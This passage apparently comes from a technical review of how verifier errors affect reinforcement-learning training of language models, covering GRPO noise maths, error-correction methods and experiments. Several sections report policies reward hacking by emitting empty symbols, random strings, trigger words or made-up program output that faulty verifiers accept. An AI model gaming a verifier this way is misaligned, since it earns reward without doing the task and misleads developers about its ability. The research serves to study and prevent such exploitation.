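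Replying without reasoning first can't be enough to make a verifier reject empty responses. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B and the Llama models had to reply with a bare YES or NO, and they accepted most of the empty responses. The verifier by Su and colleagues replies in the same way but accepted about 1%. Like xVerify, it was trained for the task. General-Verifier was too, but it reasons first. The safe verifiers in these two studies were trained for the task and replied without reasoning first. The labels may also have helped, since the annotators for xVerify marked a response as incorrect if it broke off without a clear answer.

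### Training runs with a hybrid verifier

Huang and colleagues then trained policies, which shows whether such weaknesses matter in practice. Every run started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO with eight responses per question. Math-Verify checked each response first, and a language model judged the ones it rejected. This order gives no protection against empty responses, because Math-Verify rejects them all and they all reach the language model.

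They also trained their own verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, for these runs. A strong model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 questions, and GPT-4o labelled them. The small R1-distilled model then wrote eight analyses of each response, and they fine-tuned it on the roughly 20,000 analyses whose verdict matched GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on the responses that Math-Verify had rejected.

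The scores below come from the best checkpoint of each run. For the two mathematics datasets they are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and for WebInstruct-Verified they are accuracies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Verifier in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
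| With R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 57.3 | – | – |
| With General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding a language model improved results by about 2 to 4 points, except when the model was the team's own trained verifier. To find out why, the team had GPT-4o judge 1,000 of the policy's responses at each checkpoint and compared its rewards with the verifier's. On DeepScaleR, the two sets of rewards agreed until about step 450. Then the training reward jumped, GPT-4o's reward fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. The table understates the drop in accuracy on DeepScaleR because the best checkpoint came before the collapse.

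The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one case the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy answered with an opening curly bracket. The verifier filled in the missing number from the reference, treated the answer as a set containing only 0.3, and accepted it on the grounds that a set with one member equals that member. In another case the verifier accepted a random string after writing only a copy of the string as its analysis.

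This verifier was trained on responses from a strong model that was trying to solve the problems, so it learned to tell good attempts from bad ones. None of those responses were deliberately empty, whereas Master-RM's training data included 20,000 that were.

#### Why only one verifier was exploited

In the fixed test, the R1-distilled model accepted 23.6% of single symbols without extra training and 29.5% after fine-tuning. Yet the policy never exploited the version without extra training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find a way to exploit it, but a policy of the same size found one in the fine-tuned version.

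The prompt is another possible cause. The team gave the fine-tuned verifier a prompt that included the question but not the instruction to reject random strings. If they used the same prompts in the fixed test, some of the increase in the average from 12.3% to 18.8% may also come from the prompt rather than the fine-tuning. The fixed test identified verifiers at risk but did not predict which of them a policy would exploit. Controlled experiments with planted triggers address that question more directly.

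The team also ran one training session with xVerify-3B as the second-stage verifier. At the seven reported checkpoints, from step 50 to step 550, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The policy's score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9 to 21.7, slightly above the 20.4 of the best earlier run on the same dataset. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single run that continued only about 100 steps past the point where the other verifier had failed. Because GPT-4o itself accepted 14.6% of the master keys, the rising AIME score is better evidence than agreement with GPT-4o that the policy was still solving problems.

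### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem

Benchmark developers take their wrong responses from models' attempts to answer, and some state this as a rule. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking the steps of open-ended mathematics without a reference answer, includes only mistakes that strong models make when solving problems, with no injected or edited errors, so that the responses resemble those a verifier will check in use. This is a good rule unless the verifier's verdicts are being used to train the model it checks.

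The tests by Zhao and colleagues allow a direct comparison for ten judges. The middle column gives the share of the 709 wrong responses in VerifyBench-Hard that each judge accepted, calculated from accuracy and macro F1 as before.

| Judge | Wrong attempts accepted (%) | Empty responses accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| o1 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 12.6 |
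| Master-RM-7B | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| Verifier by Su and colleagues | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.7 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 80.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| General-Verifier | 55.7 | 9.7 |

Master-RM-7B and Qwen2.5-72B differ by only 2 points on wrong attempts but by 67 points on empty responses. A developer choosing between them by their VerifyBench-Hard scores would have little reason to expect that one of them could ruin a training run.

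Adding a few empty responses to an existing benchmark would not help much if it still reported a single score. If ten of 1,000 items were empty responses, a judge that accepted all ten would lose one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error. The benchmark has to report the false positive rate separately for each kind of empty response.

The judges in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) audits seven judges before training, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model from Alibaba. The six older judges had balanced accuracies between 0.933 and 0.988 on 1,000 of the policy's own responses, half of them correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.967, although it had accepted 77.9% of the claims with a vague justification.

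## What random verifier errors do to training

Even an accurate verifier can give most of its rewards to wrong answers if the policy rarely answers correctly. Suppose that 5% of responses are correct and that the verifier has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 responses, 500 are correct, and the verifier accepts 450 of them. It also accepts 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so 49% of the 925 rewards go to correct responses. Once half of the policy's responses are correct, the same verifier accepts 4,500 correct responses and 250 wrong ones, and 95% of the rewards go to correct responses.

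The undeserved rewards do the most damage in groups with no correct response. At a solve rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight have no correct response, and the verifier accepts at least one wrong response in a third of them. The policy therefore moves towards a wrong answer in 22% of all groups.

Training can still work with such rewards. A correct response has a 90% chance of a reward and a wrong one 5%, so over many groups the policy moves towards correct responses. This holds if the errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct. Errors that depend on the question or the wording of a response can affect training very differently.

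### How random errors scale the reward signal

Let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let v be the verdict. On average, v is 1 − FNR for correct responses and FPR for wrong ones. A single formula covers both cases:

E[v | c] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) c = FPR + J c.

If the policy solves a share p of its attempts, the average verdict in a large group is FPR + J p. GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, which leaves

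(FPR + J c) − (FPR + J p) = J (c − p).

The false positive rate cancels. What remains is the signal from an accurate verifier, c − p, multiplied by J. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, this is the whole effect on the average update. GRPO does divide by it, and noise changes the standard deviation too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the GRPO gradient shrinks by the factor

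J × σ / σ_v,

where σ = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of accurate verdicts, σ_v = √(q(1 − q)) is that of the noisy ones, and q = FPR + J p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The factor is never above 1.

Cai and colleagues measured two real verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker had no false positives and an FNR of 10.4%, while a language model had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%. The table lists J and the GRPO factor at two solve rates for both verifiers and for the invented one above.

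| Verifier | FPR (%) | FNR (%) | J | GRPO factor, 5% solved | GRPO factor, 50% solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.850 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Rule-based checker | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.896 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6 | 16.2 | 0.502 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The language model's errors remove about half of the signal when the policy solves half of the questions, and more than three quarters when it solves 5%. At 5%, the language model accepts 36% of all responses, mostly wrong ones. This raises the standard deviation of the reward, which GRPO divides by, from 0.22 to 0.48. The rule-based checker's false negatives make acceptances rarer and the standard deviation slightly smaller, which offsets part of the loss in J.

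### Learning speed and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether noise only slows learning or can also change where it ends. They treat the possible responses to one question as a population with correct and wrong members. GRPO increases the share of responses with above-average rewards, much as natural selection increases the share of fitter types. If b is the share of wrong responses, it changes over time as

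db/dt = −η × (J / σ_v) × [b(1 − b)]²,

where η is the learning rate and J / σ_v is the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses. The factor b(1 − b) appears twice. GRPO needs both kinds of response to make a comparison, and changes to the model's parameters have little effect on b when it is already close to 0 or 1.

The other factors can't be negative, so the sign of J decides the direction:

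- If J is positive, the share of wrong responses falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, nothing changes on average.
- If J is negative, wrong responses take over.

When J is positive, training with a noisy verifier reaches the same end point as training with an accurate one, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. The policy must already solve the question occasionally, because GRPO can't make a response more likely if the policy never produces it.

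#### The experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests were the accurate verifier, and the team flipped the test verdicts at random to reach a chosen FPR and FNR. They used groups of eight responses and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

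The table includes the change in accuracy as a fraction of the change under the accurate verifier. The last column shows the initial training speed that the theory predicts, also relative to the accurate verifier. This prediction comes from Bay and Yearick's formula for the GRPO update, applied to groups of eight and assuming for simplicity that the policy starts with a 12.8% chance of solving each problem.

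| FPR (%) | FNR (%) | J | Solved after training (%) | Change (points) | Relative change | Predicted relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 | +8.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 18.6 | +5.8 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 16.0 | +3.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 | +1.8 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 | +0.6 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.16 | −12.6 | −1.58 | −0.08 |

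For J of zero or more, the results follow the predicted order and are fairly close to the predicted size. For J = −0.1, the theory predicts a slow decline, at about a twelfth of the speed of normal learning, but the policy lost almost all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because a failing policy may write longer responses that reach the length limit. The training software gives these a reward of zero even if they were heading for a correct answer, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

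Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are too short to confirm that noisy training reaches the same end point as accurate training. After two passes over the data, every noisy run was still behind accurate training.

#### Why false positives cost more at the same J

In the two settings with J = 0.3, the policy gained 3.2 points when all the errors were false negatives and 1.8 points when all were false positives.

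At the starting accuracy, the verifier with an FNR of 70% accepts only 3.8% of responses, but all of those are correct. The verifier with an FPR of 70% accepts 74%, and about one in six of those is correct. Both have the same J, but σ_v is 0.19 for the first and 0.44 for the second. GRPO divides by σ_v, so the first verifier gives a stronger signal. In groups of eight, the difference in signal is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the first verifier often rejects the whole group.

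The formula is symmetrical, however, so the two verifiers give equally strong signals at a solve rate of 50%, and above that the one with false positives does better. The paper's results for the end of training are consistent with this. If a verifier has no false negatives, the share of wrong responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with any false negatives it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

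These rates are evidence against the finding that false negatives are easier to tolerate, although Rad and colleagues cite them as support for it. The rates apply to a policy that is almost always right, whereas the policy in the experiment was wrong about four times in five. For random errors, the paper's advice that false positives are especially dangerous therefore holds mainly while the policy gets most questions wrong. The observed difference is also small, at 1.4 points, or about eight of the 594 problems.

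#### The effect of a KL penalty

Many training systems penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model, and a coefficient β sets the strength of this KL penalty. Rad and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments, but they show mathematically that it stops training before the policy reaches perfect accuracy. Training stops when the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Random verifier errors weaken the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty, so they lower the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

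El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for this. If p₀ is the starting model's solve rate, then after each round of training the new solve rate is

p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀) / p₀) × exp(−J / (β σ_v))),

where σ_v comes from the solve rate of the previous round. For p₀ = 20% and β = 1, a value chosen for illustration, repeating the formula leads to a solve rate of 68% with an accurate verifier. It leads to 60% with the rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues measured and to 41% with the language model. If β is 0.1, all three end above 99.9%. By this formula, random errors lower the end point noticeably only when the penalty is strong. A policy trained for a fixed number of steps can also finish lower because it learns more slowly.

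### Experiments that seem to disagree

Published estimates of the damage from random errors range from almost nothing to half of a policy's accuracy. The studies flipped rewards in different ways. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each response's reward separately. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, either did the same or flipped the rewards of a whole group together. Lv and colleagues, whose 2025 results Gupta and Joshi summarise, flipped all the rewards for a chosen share of questions.

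| Study | Policy and task | What was flipped together | Flip rates | J | Result | With accurate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, basic Python problems | Whole group | 30% | 0.4 | About 2 points lower | 89.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, basic Python problems | One response | 10% | 0.8 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Whole question | 40% | 0.2 | 72.0 | 75.9 |
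| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Whole question | 30% | 0.4 | Collapse | – |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | One response | FPR 30%, FNR 40% | 0.3 | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | One response | FPR 40%, FNR 50% | 0.1 | 35.0 | 65.7 |

The first two rows summarize the same kind of run differently. The first is an average over two late checkpoints, and the second is the best checkpoint.

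#### Errors shared by a group

Judging by J alone, flipping 30% of groups should do more damage than flipping 10% of responses, but Plesner and colleagues found the reverse. They explain that flipping a whole group changes the sign of each advantage but not its size, because every reward r becomes 1 − r, the group average μ becomes 1 − μ, and the standard deviation stays the same. If a group is flipped with probability x, each advantage is on average (1 − 2x) times its accurate value, so the policy still moves in the right direction as long as x is below one half.

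At a rate of 10%, flipping the rewards of single responses affects about 57% of groups of eight, while flipping whole groups affects 10%. When every response in a group is wrong, a whole-group flip gives them all a reward of 1, so the rewards still don't differ and there is no update. Flipping a single reward instead reinforces one wrong response. These updates cancel out on average, but they add a lot of noise to a training run of limited length.

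At a flip rate of 10%, flips that affected responses separately lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points for both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Flips shared by the whole group lowered it by at most 1.4 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, and all of them used the same 90 validation problems, so the evidence is limited. Plesner and colleagues warn against treating their result as a safe threshold. At a group flip rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

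Neither design closely matches a real verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on the eight responses in a group, which suggests that real errors are partly shared. But a rule-based checker that can't read the reference answer rejects correct and wrong responses alike, so the whole group gets no reward.

#### The policy matters as well

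Lv and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B fit the theory at flip rates of 40% and 50%. The model started at 4.8% on MATH-500 and reached 72.0% when 40% of questions had flipped rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, it did not learn. The results for Llama-3.1-8B do not fit, because the model collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning. Lv and colleagues trained with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network instead of comparing a group of responses.

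Another result contradicts the prediction at J = 0 in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi report that training on random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may amplify habits the Qwen model already has, such as working through problems in code, or the model may have seen the test problems before, since it can complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text. Either way, an improvement on MATH-500 with a Qwen model is weak evidence that the verifier's signal was good.

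#### The largest losses

El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points across five models and two tasks. They used Dr. GRPO with a fixed number of passes over the data and a KL penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into lower final accuracy. They also left out ratio clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Gupta and Joshi point out that restoring clipping in a short test raised the score of noisy training by about 6 points, so the setup accounts for some of the loss.

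Chance probably accounts for some of it too. Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.8 points at J = 0.7 but only 0.2 points at J = 0.3, where the verifier was noisier. More noise should not help, so differences of a point or two between these runs mean little.

#### Methods that use the verdict twice

The derivation of J applies to the reward term of GRPO, where subtracting the group average removes the false positive rate. Some methods use the verdict in a second term without subtracting anything. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, add a bonus for varied responses to the GRPO objective and give it only to responses that the verifier accepts. They call the measure effective entropy, H_eff:

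H_eff = −Σ r(y) π(y) log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability of a response y and r(y) is its reward. The restriction matters because the ordinary version, H_seq, counts all responses and so also rewards variety among wrong answers.

With a noisy verifier, the average of r(y) is FPR + J c(y), where c(y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the formula turns the bonus into

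FPR × H_seq + J × H_eff.

The false positive rate does not cancel here, and it brings back the variety among wrong answers that the method was designed to exclude. With the language model that Cai and colleagues measured, the weights would be 0.336 and 0.502. Fu and colleagues trained with Math-Verify, which seldom accepts a wrong answer, so this problem should have been small in their runs.

### Correcting for known error rates

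If a developer knows both error rates, it is possible to undo their effect on the average reward. The backward correction, which both Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues adapt from research on mislabelled training data, replaces each verdict v with

(v − FPR) / J.

For the language model with an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%, the reward becomes +1.32 for an acceptance and −0.67 for a rejection. A correct response then earns 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1 on average, and a wrong response earns 0.336 × 1.32 − 0.664 × 0.67 = 0, the same as with an accurate verifier.

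Subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because the normalised advantages stay the same. Both teams noticed this and also changed the algorithm.

#### Rescaling the update

El Mansouri and colleagues applied the correction to Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and tested it on GSM8K with artificial noise. With accurate rewards, Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.33% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.69%.

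| FPR / FNR (%) | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected (%) | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 15 | 0.8 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 10 / 20 | 0.7 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 20 / 30 | 0.5 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 30 / 40 | 0.3 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 40 / 50 | 0.1 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

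The correction helped in every row. In three of them, Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noisy rewards than with accurate ones, by up to 5.4 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise.

The correction may have helped simply by weakening the KL penalty. Because the team used the same two error rates for every question, the corrected advantage is the noisy advantage divided by J. This has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by J, which weakens it, and then dividing the whole objective by J. If the penalty was too strong for Llama-3.2-1B, weakening it would help with or without noise. A fairer baseline would be uncorrected training with a retuned penalty and learning rate.

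For GRPO itself, the team also replaces the standard deviation of the verdicts with an estimate of its noise-free value. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part caused by verifier errors. In a small group, the resulting variance estimate can be negative. For example, if the language-model verifier accepts one response out of eight, the estimate is about −0.5, because the verifier would normally accept more than two of eight wrong responses. The software then substitutes a small positive number, which affects how strongly the policy learns from that group.

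The team then replaced the artificial noise with real reward models. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training questions and altered half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, had an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2%. With Dr. GRPO, correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.52% to 59.21% on GSM8K, the largest gain. The other three gains on GSM8K were between 2.3 and 4.5 points, and the two on programming problems were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

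One comparison in the paper suggests that many of the reported gains could be due to chance. According to the paper's proof, using the backward correction in GRPO without the new variance estimate should be equivalent to using no correction. But the model scored 72.82% with this correction and 76.47% without it, a gap of 3.7 points, which is larger than most of the reported gains.

#### Reweighting with only one error rate

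Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate (FNR). An accepted response gets the weight FNR and a rejected one gets FNR − 1. With the rule-based checker's FNR of 10.4%, these weights are +0.104 and −0.896. The average weight is zero for correct responses and −J for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, and correct ones become more likely because probabilities must add up to 1.

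To estimate the FNR during training, the team sends a random sample of the checker's rejections to TinyV, a small language model that looks for wrongly rejected answers. If a checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses and TinyV overturns 5 of 60 sampled rejections, then an estimated 50 of the 600 rejections are false negatives, which gives an FNR of 50 / 450, or 11%. The estimate treats TinyV's decisions and the checker's acceptances as correct.

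The team compared this method with three alternatives. The scores are average accuracies over six mathematics benchmarks. For the "appeals" column, the team used TinyV's decisions to change the rewards but did not correct the update.

| Policy | Untrained (%) | Rule-based checker (%) | Language model as judge (%) | Checker with appeals (%) | Appeals and forward correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
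| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using a language model as the judge gave worse results than the checker for all four policies and left Llama-3.2-3B below its untrained score. Random errors with a positive J should only slow learning, so either the judge's errors were not random or its J fell below zero on Llama's responses.

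It is unclear why the forward correction works. Its weight equals the verdict minus (1 − FNR), which is the same for every response, and subtracting a constant from all rewards does not change the average direction of the update. However, Cai and colleagues also put the weights directly into the update in place of GRPO's normalised advantages, so a group of eight rejected responses pushes the policy away from all eight, whereas GRPO would do nothing. This may explain much of the gain.

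#### What the corrections assume

Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every question and every response. Cai and colleagues tested a verifier with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for both kinds of format. The backward correction reached 31.2% and the forward correction 31.9%. Correcting with constant rates can't remove an error that depends on the format, so this result also suggests that much of the gain came from the change to the update itself.

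The estimated error rates must also be roughly right. The backward correction divides by J, so overestimating the error rates makes the rewards larger and noisier. In tests with deliberately wrong rates, it performed worse when the estimates were too high, while the forward correction was hardly affected. El Mansouri and colleagues calculate that their 747 correct and 747 wrong examples estimate J only to within 0.108 at 95% confidence. For their two mathematics reward models, this makes the size of the correction uncertain by 18% to 24%.

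The error rates also change as the policy does, so Cai and colleagues keep updating their estimate. But no estimate of the average rates can help with errors that depend on the policy's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such errors even with the true rates. They also report that nobody had tested either method against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

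## What happens when the policy can learn to trigger a verifier's errors

The corrections for random errors assume that the policy can't influence when the verifier makes a mistake. But a verifier, whether a program or a language model, tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses, so a policy that earns a reward from one mistake can learn to trigger it again.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

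Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish systematic errors from random ones. With v for the verdict and c for the correctness of response y to question q, as before, random errors satisfy

P(v | q, y, c) = P(v | c).

Errors are systematic if the question or the response also affects the chance of a mistake. Random errors have the same FPR and FNR throughout training, but systematic error rates can change whenever the policy changes what it writes. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

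A checker that rejects every answer in English produces systematic false negatives. A policy can avoid them by switching languages, but it can't exploit them because they never give it a reward for a wrong answer.

A checker that accepts every response containing the word "python" produces systematic false positives. Whether they are exploitable depends on the policy. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with this checker, the model never wrote the word, the false positive rate stayed at 0%, and training went about as well as with an accurate verifier. Two other models learned to use the word and stopped solving the problems.

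If a checker accepts half of the wrong responses that contain a particular word and rejects all other wrong responses, each verdict on those containing the word is partly random. The errors are still systematic, because including the word raises a wrong response's chance of a reward from zero to 50%.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues used a task that a program can check perfectly, so that they could plant errors in a verifier and still measure the policy's real accuracy. The task was to compute sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four responses to each of 64 new questions per step. They then gave each policy 16 attempts at each of 500 other questions. The table shows the share of correct attempts.

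| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
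| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by up to 13.5, which is consistent with slower learning in a run of fixed length. The last three verifiers did far more damage. The false positive rate of the verifier that accepted close-enough answers rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned a reward, so rewards within a group barely differed and the policy had little to learn from.

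The two trigger words had different effects because the policy used them differently. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start and then worked through the sum as before. With "python", it wrote something like a program and made up the output. The sum above equals 79.637, but the made-up output was −33.054.

The "Certainly" policy kept most of its ability. Given 16 attempts, the Qwen version solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% after accurate training. The "python" version solved 4.0%, compared with 86.2% for the untrained model. Some of the rise from 20.6% to 64.3% with "Certainly" may reflect less random output, since the untrained model scored 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature.

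J can't explain the collapse, because only a negative J predicts one and the "python" verifier's J can't be negative. That verifier never rejects a correct answer, so its J is 1 minus its false positive rate.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Each time, "Certainly" stalled training and "python" made it collapse.

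#### Tolerances for close answers

Accepting close answers is the most realistic of the planted errors, because real checkers often allow for rounding. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that does this, so that it accepted close but wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This verifier makes no more mistakes than the original on the same responses, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. Perhaps the one-sided reward taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

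Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapsed at every tolerance except 0.0001, and even there it stopped improving early. The three-stage program in which Xin found off-by-one errors uses the same 0.0001 tolerance.

#### A checker that rejects English

The checker that rejects English slowed training but did not stop it. At first it rejected nearly every correct answer. If those errors had been random, J would have been close to zero and the policy would have learned almost nothing. But the errors depended on the language of the answer, and both models learned to avoid them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words, which caused the language-detection program to misidentify the language. The FNR then fell quickly and accuracy rose.

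Two errors can do more harm together than separately. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule that rejects English answers with the "Certainly" rule, and gave rejection priority when both applied. Qwen still only learned more slowly, because its Chinese answers didn't contain "Certainly". OLMo collapsed completely, although neither rule alone had made it collapse.

### Which triggers cause a collapse

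Egashira and colleagues proposed that the outcome depends on how common the trigger is before training and on whether responses that contain it tend to be correct. They measure the second factor with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A\*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t.

S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A\*(y) is the advantage that an accurate verifier would give response y. In the earlier group of four, the advantage is +1.73 for the one correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.58 if it appears in the correct response and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong responses.

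They collected 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained one policy for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about 30 with a negative one. In each run, the verifier accepted any response that contained the phrase. Four examples show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency (%) | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
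|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase when adding a number |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the problem without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct working |

A common trigger phrase associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while a rarer one disappeared during training and did no harm. Phrases associated with correct answers stalled training whether they were common or rare, because the policy picked them up while learning to solve the problems.

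The four examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the drop in accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The phrase "to the result" has the largest absolute product (0.033) and stalled training, while "reason step by" has a product half as large and caused a collapse. The two factors do seem to matter, but the evidence comes from one model with one run per phrase, and "rare" means about 5%. Egashira and colleagues also knew the trigger in every run, whereas a developer with a real verifier usually doesn't.

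### Triggers that work only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also tested verifiers that accept a response with the trigger only some of the time. With an 80% chance of acceptance, "python" no longer caused a complete collapse. The Qwen policy began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100, ending below the level reached with an accurate verifier. With a 50% chance, neither policy exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

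Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. This can't be the reason, because an accurate verifier's rewards determine the conditional advantage, and those rewards don't depend on how often the faulty verifier accepts the trigger.

A more likely reason is that solving the problems eventually earns more reward than using the trigger. A policy that always writes "python" and is always wrong earns an average reward of 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the verifier. The policies earn about 0.2 at the start, and an accurately trained policy earns about 0.9. The outcome then depends on whether the policy learns to solve the problems before it starts relying on the trigger. This would explain the Qwen policy's recovery at 80%, but nobody has tested it.

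### Occasional checks by a perfect verifier

A developer who can't use a perfect verifier at every step might use one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with a perfect one. For errors that had stalled training, using the perfect verifier once every ten steps was enough to let training progress, though with a delay. For the "python" error, the same rate only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect verifier on every second step.

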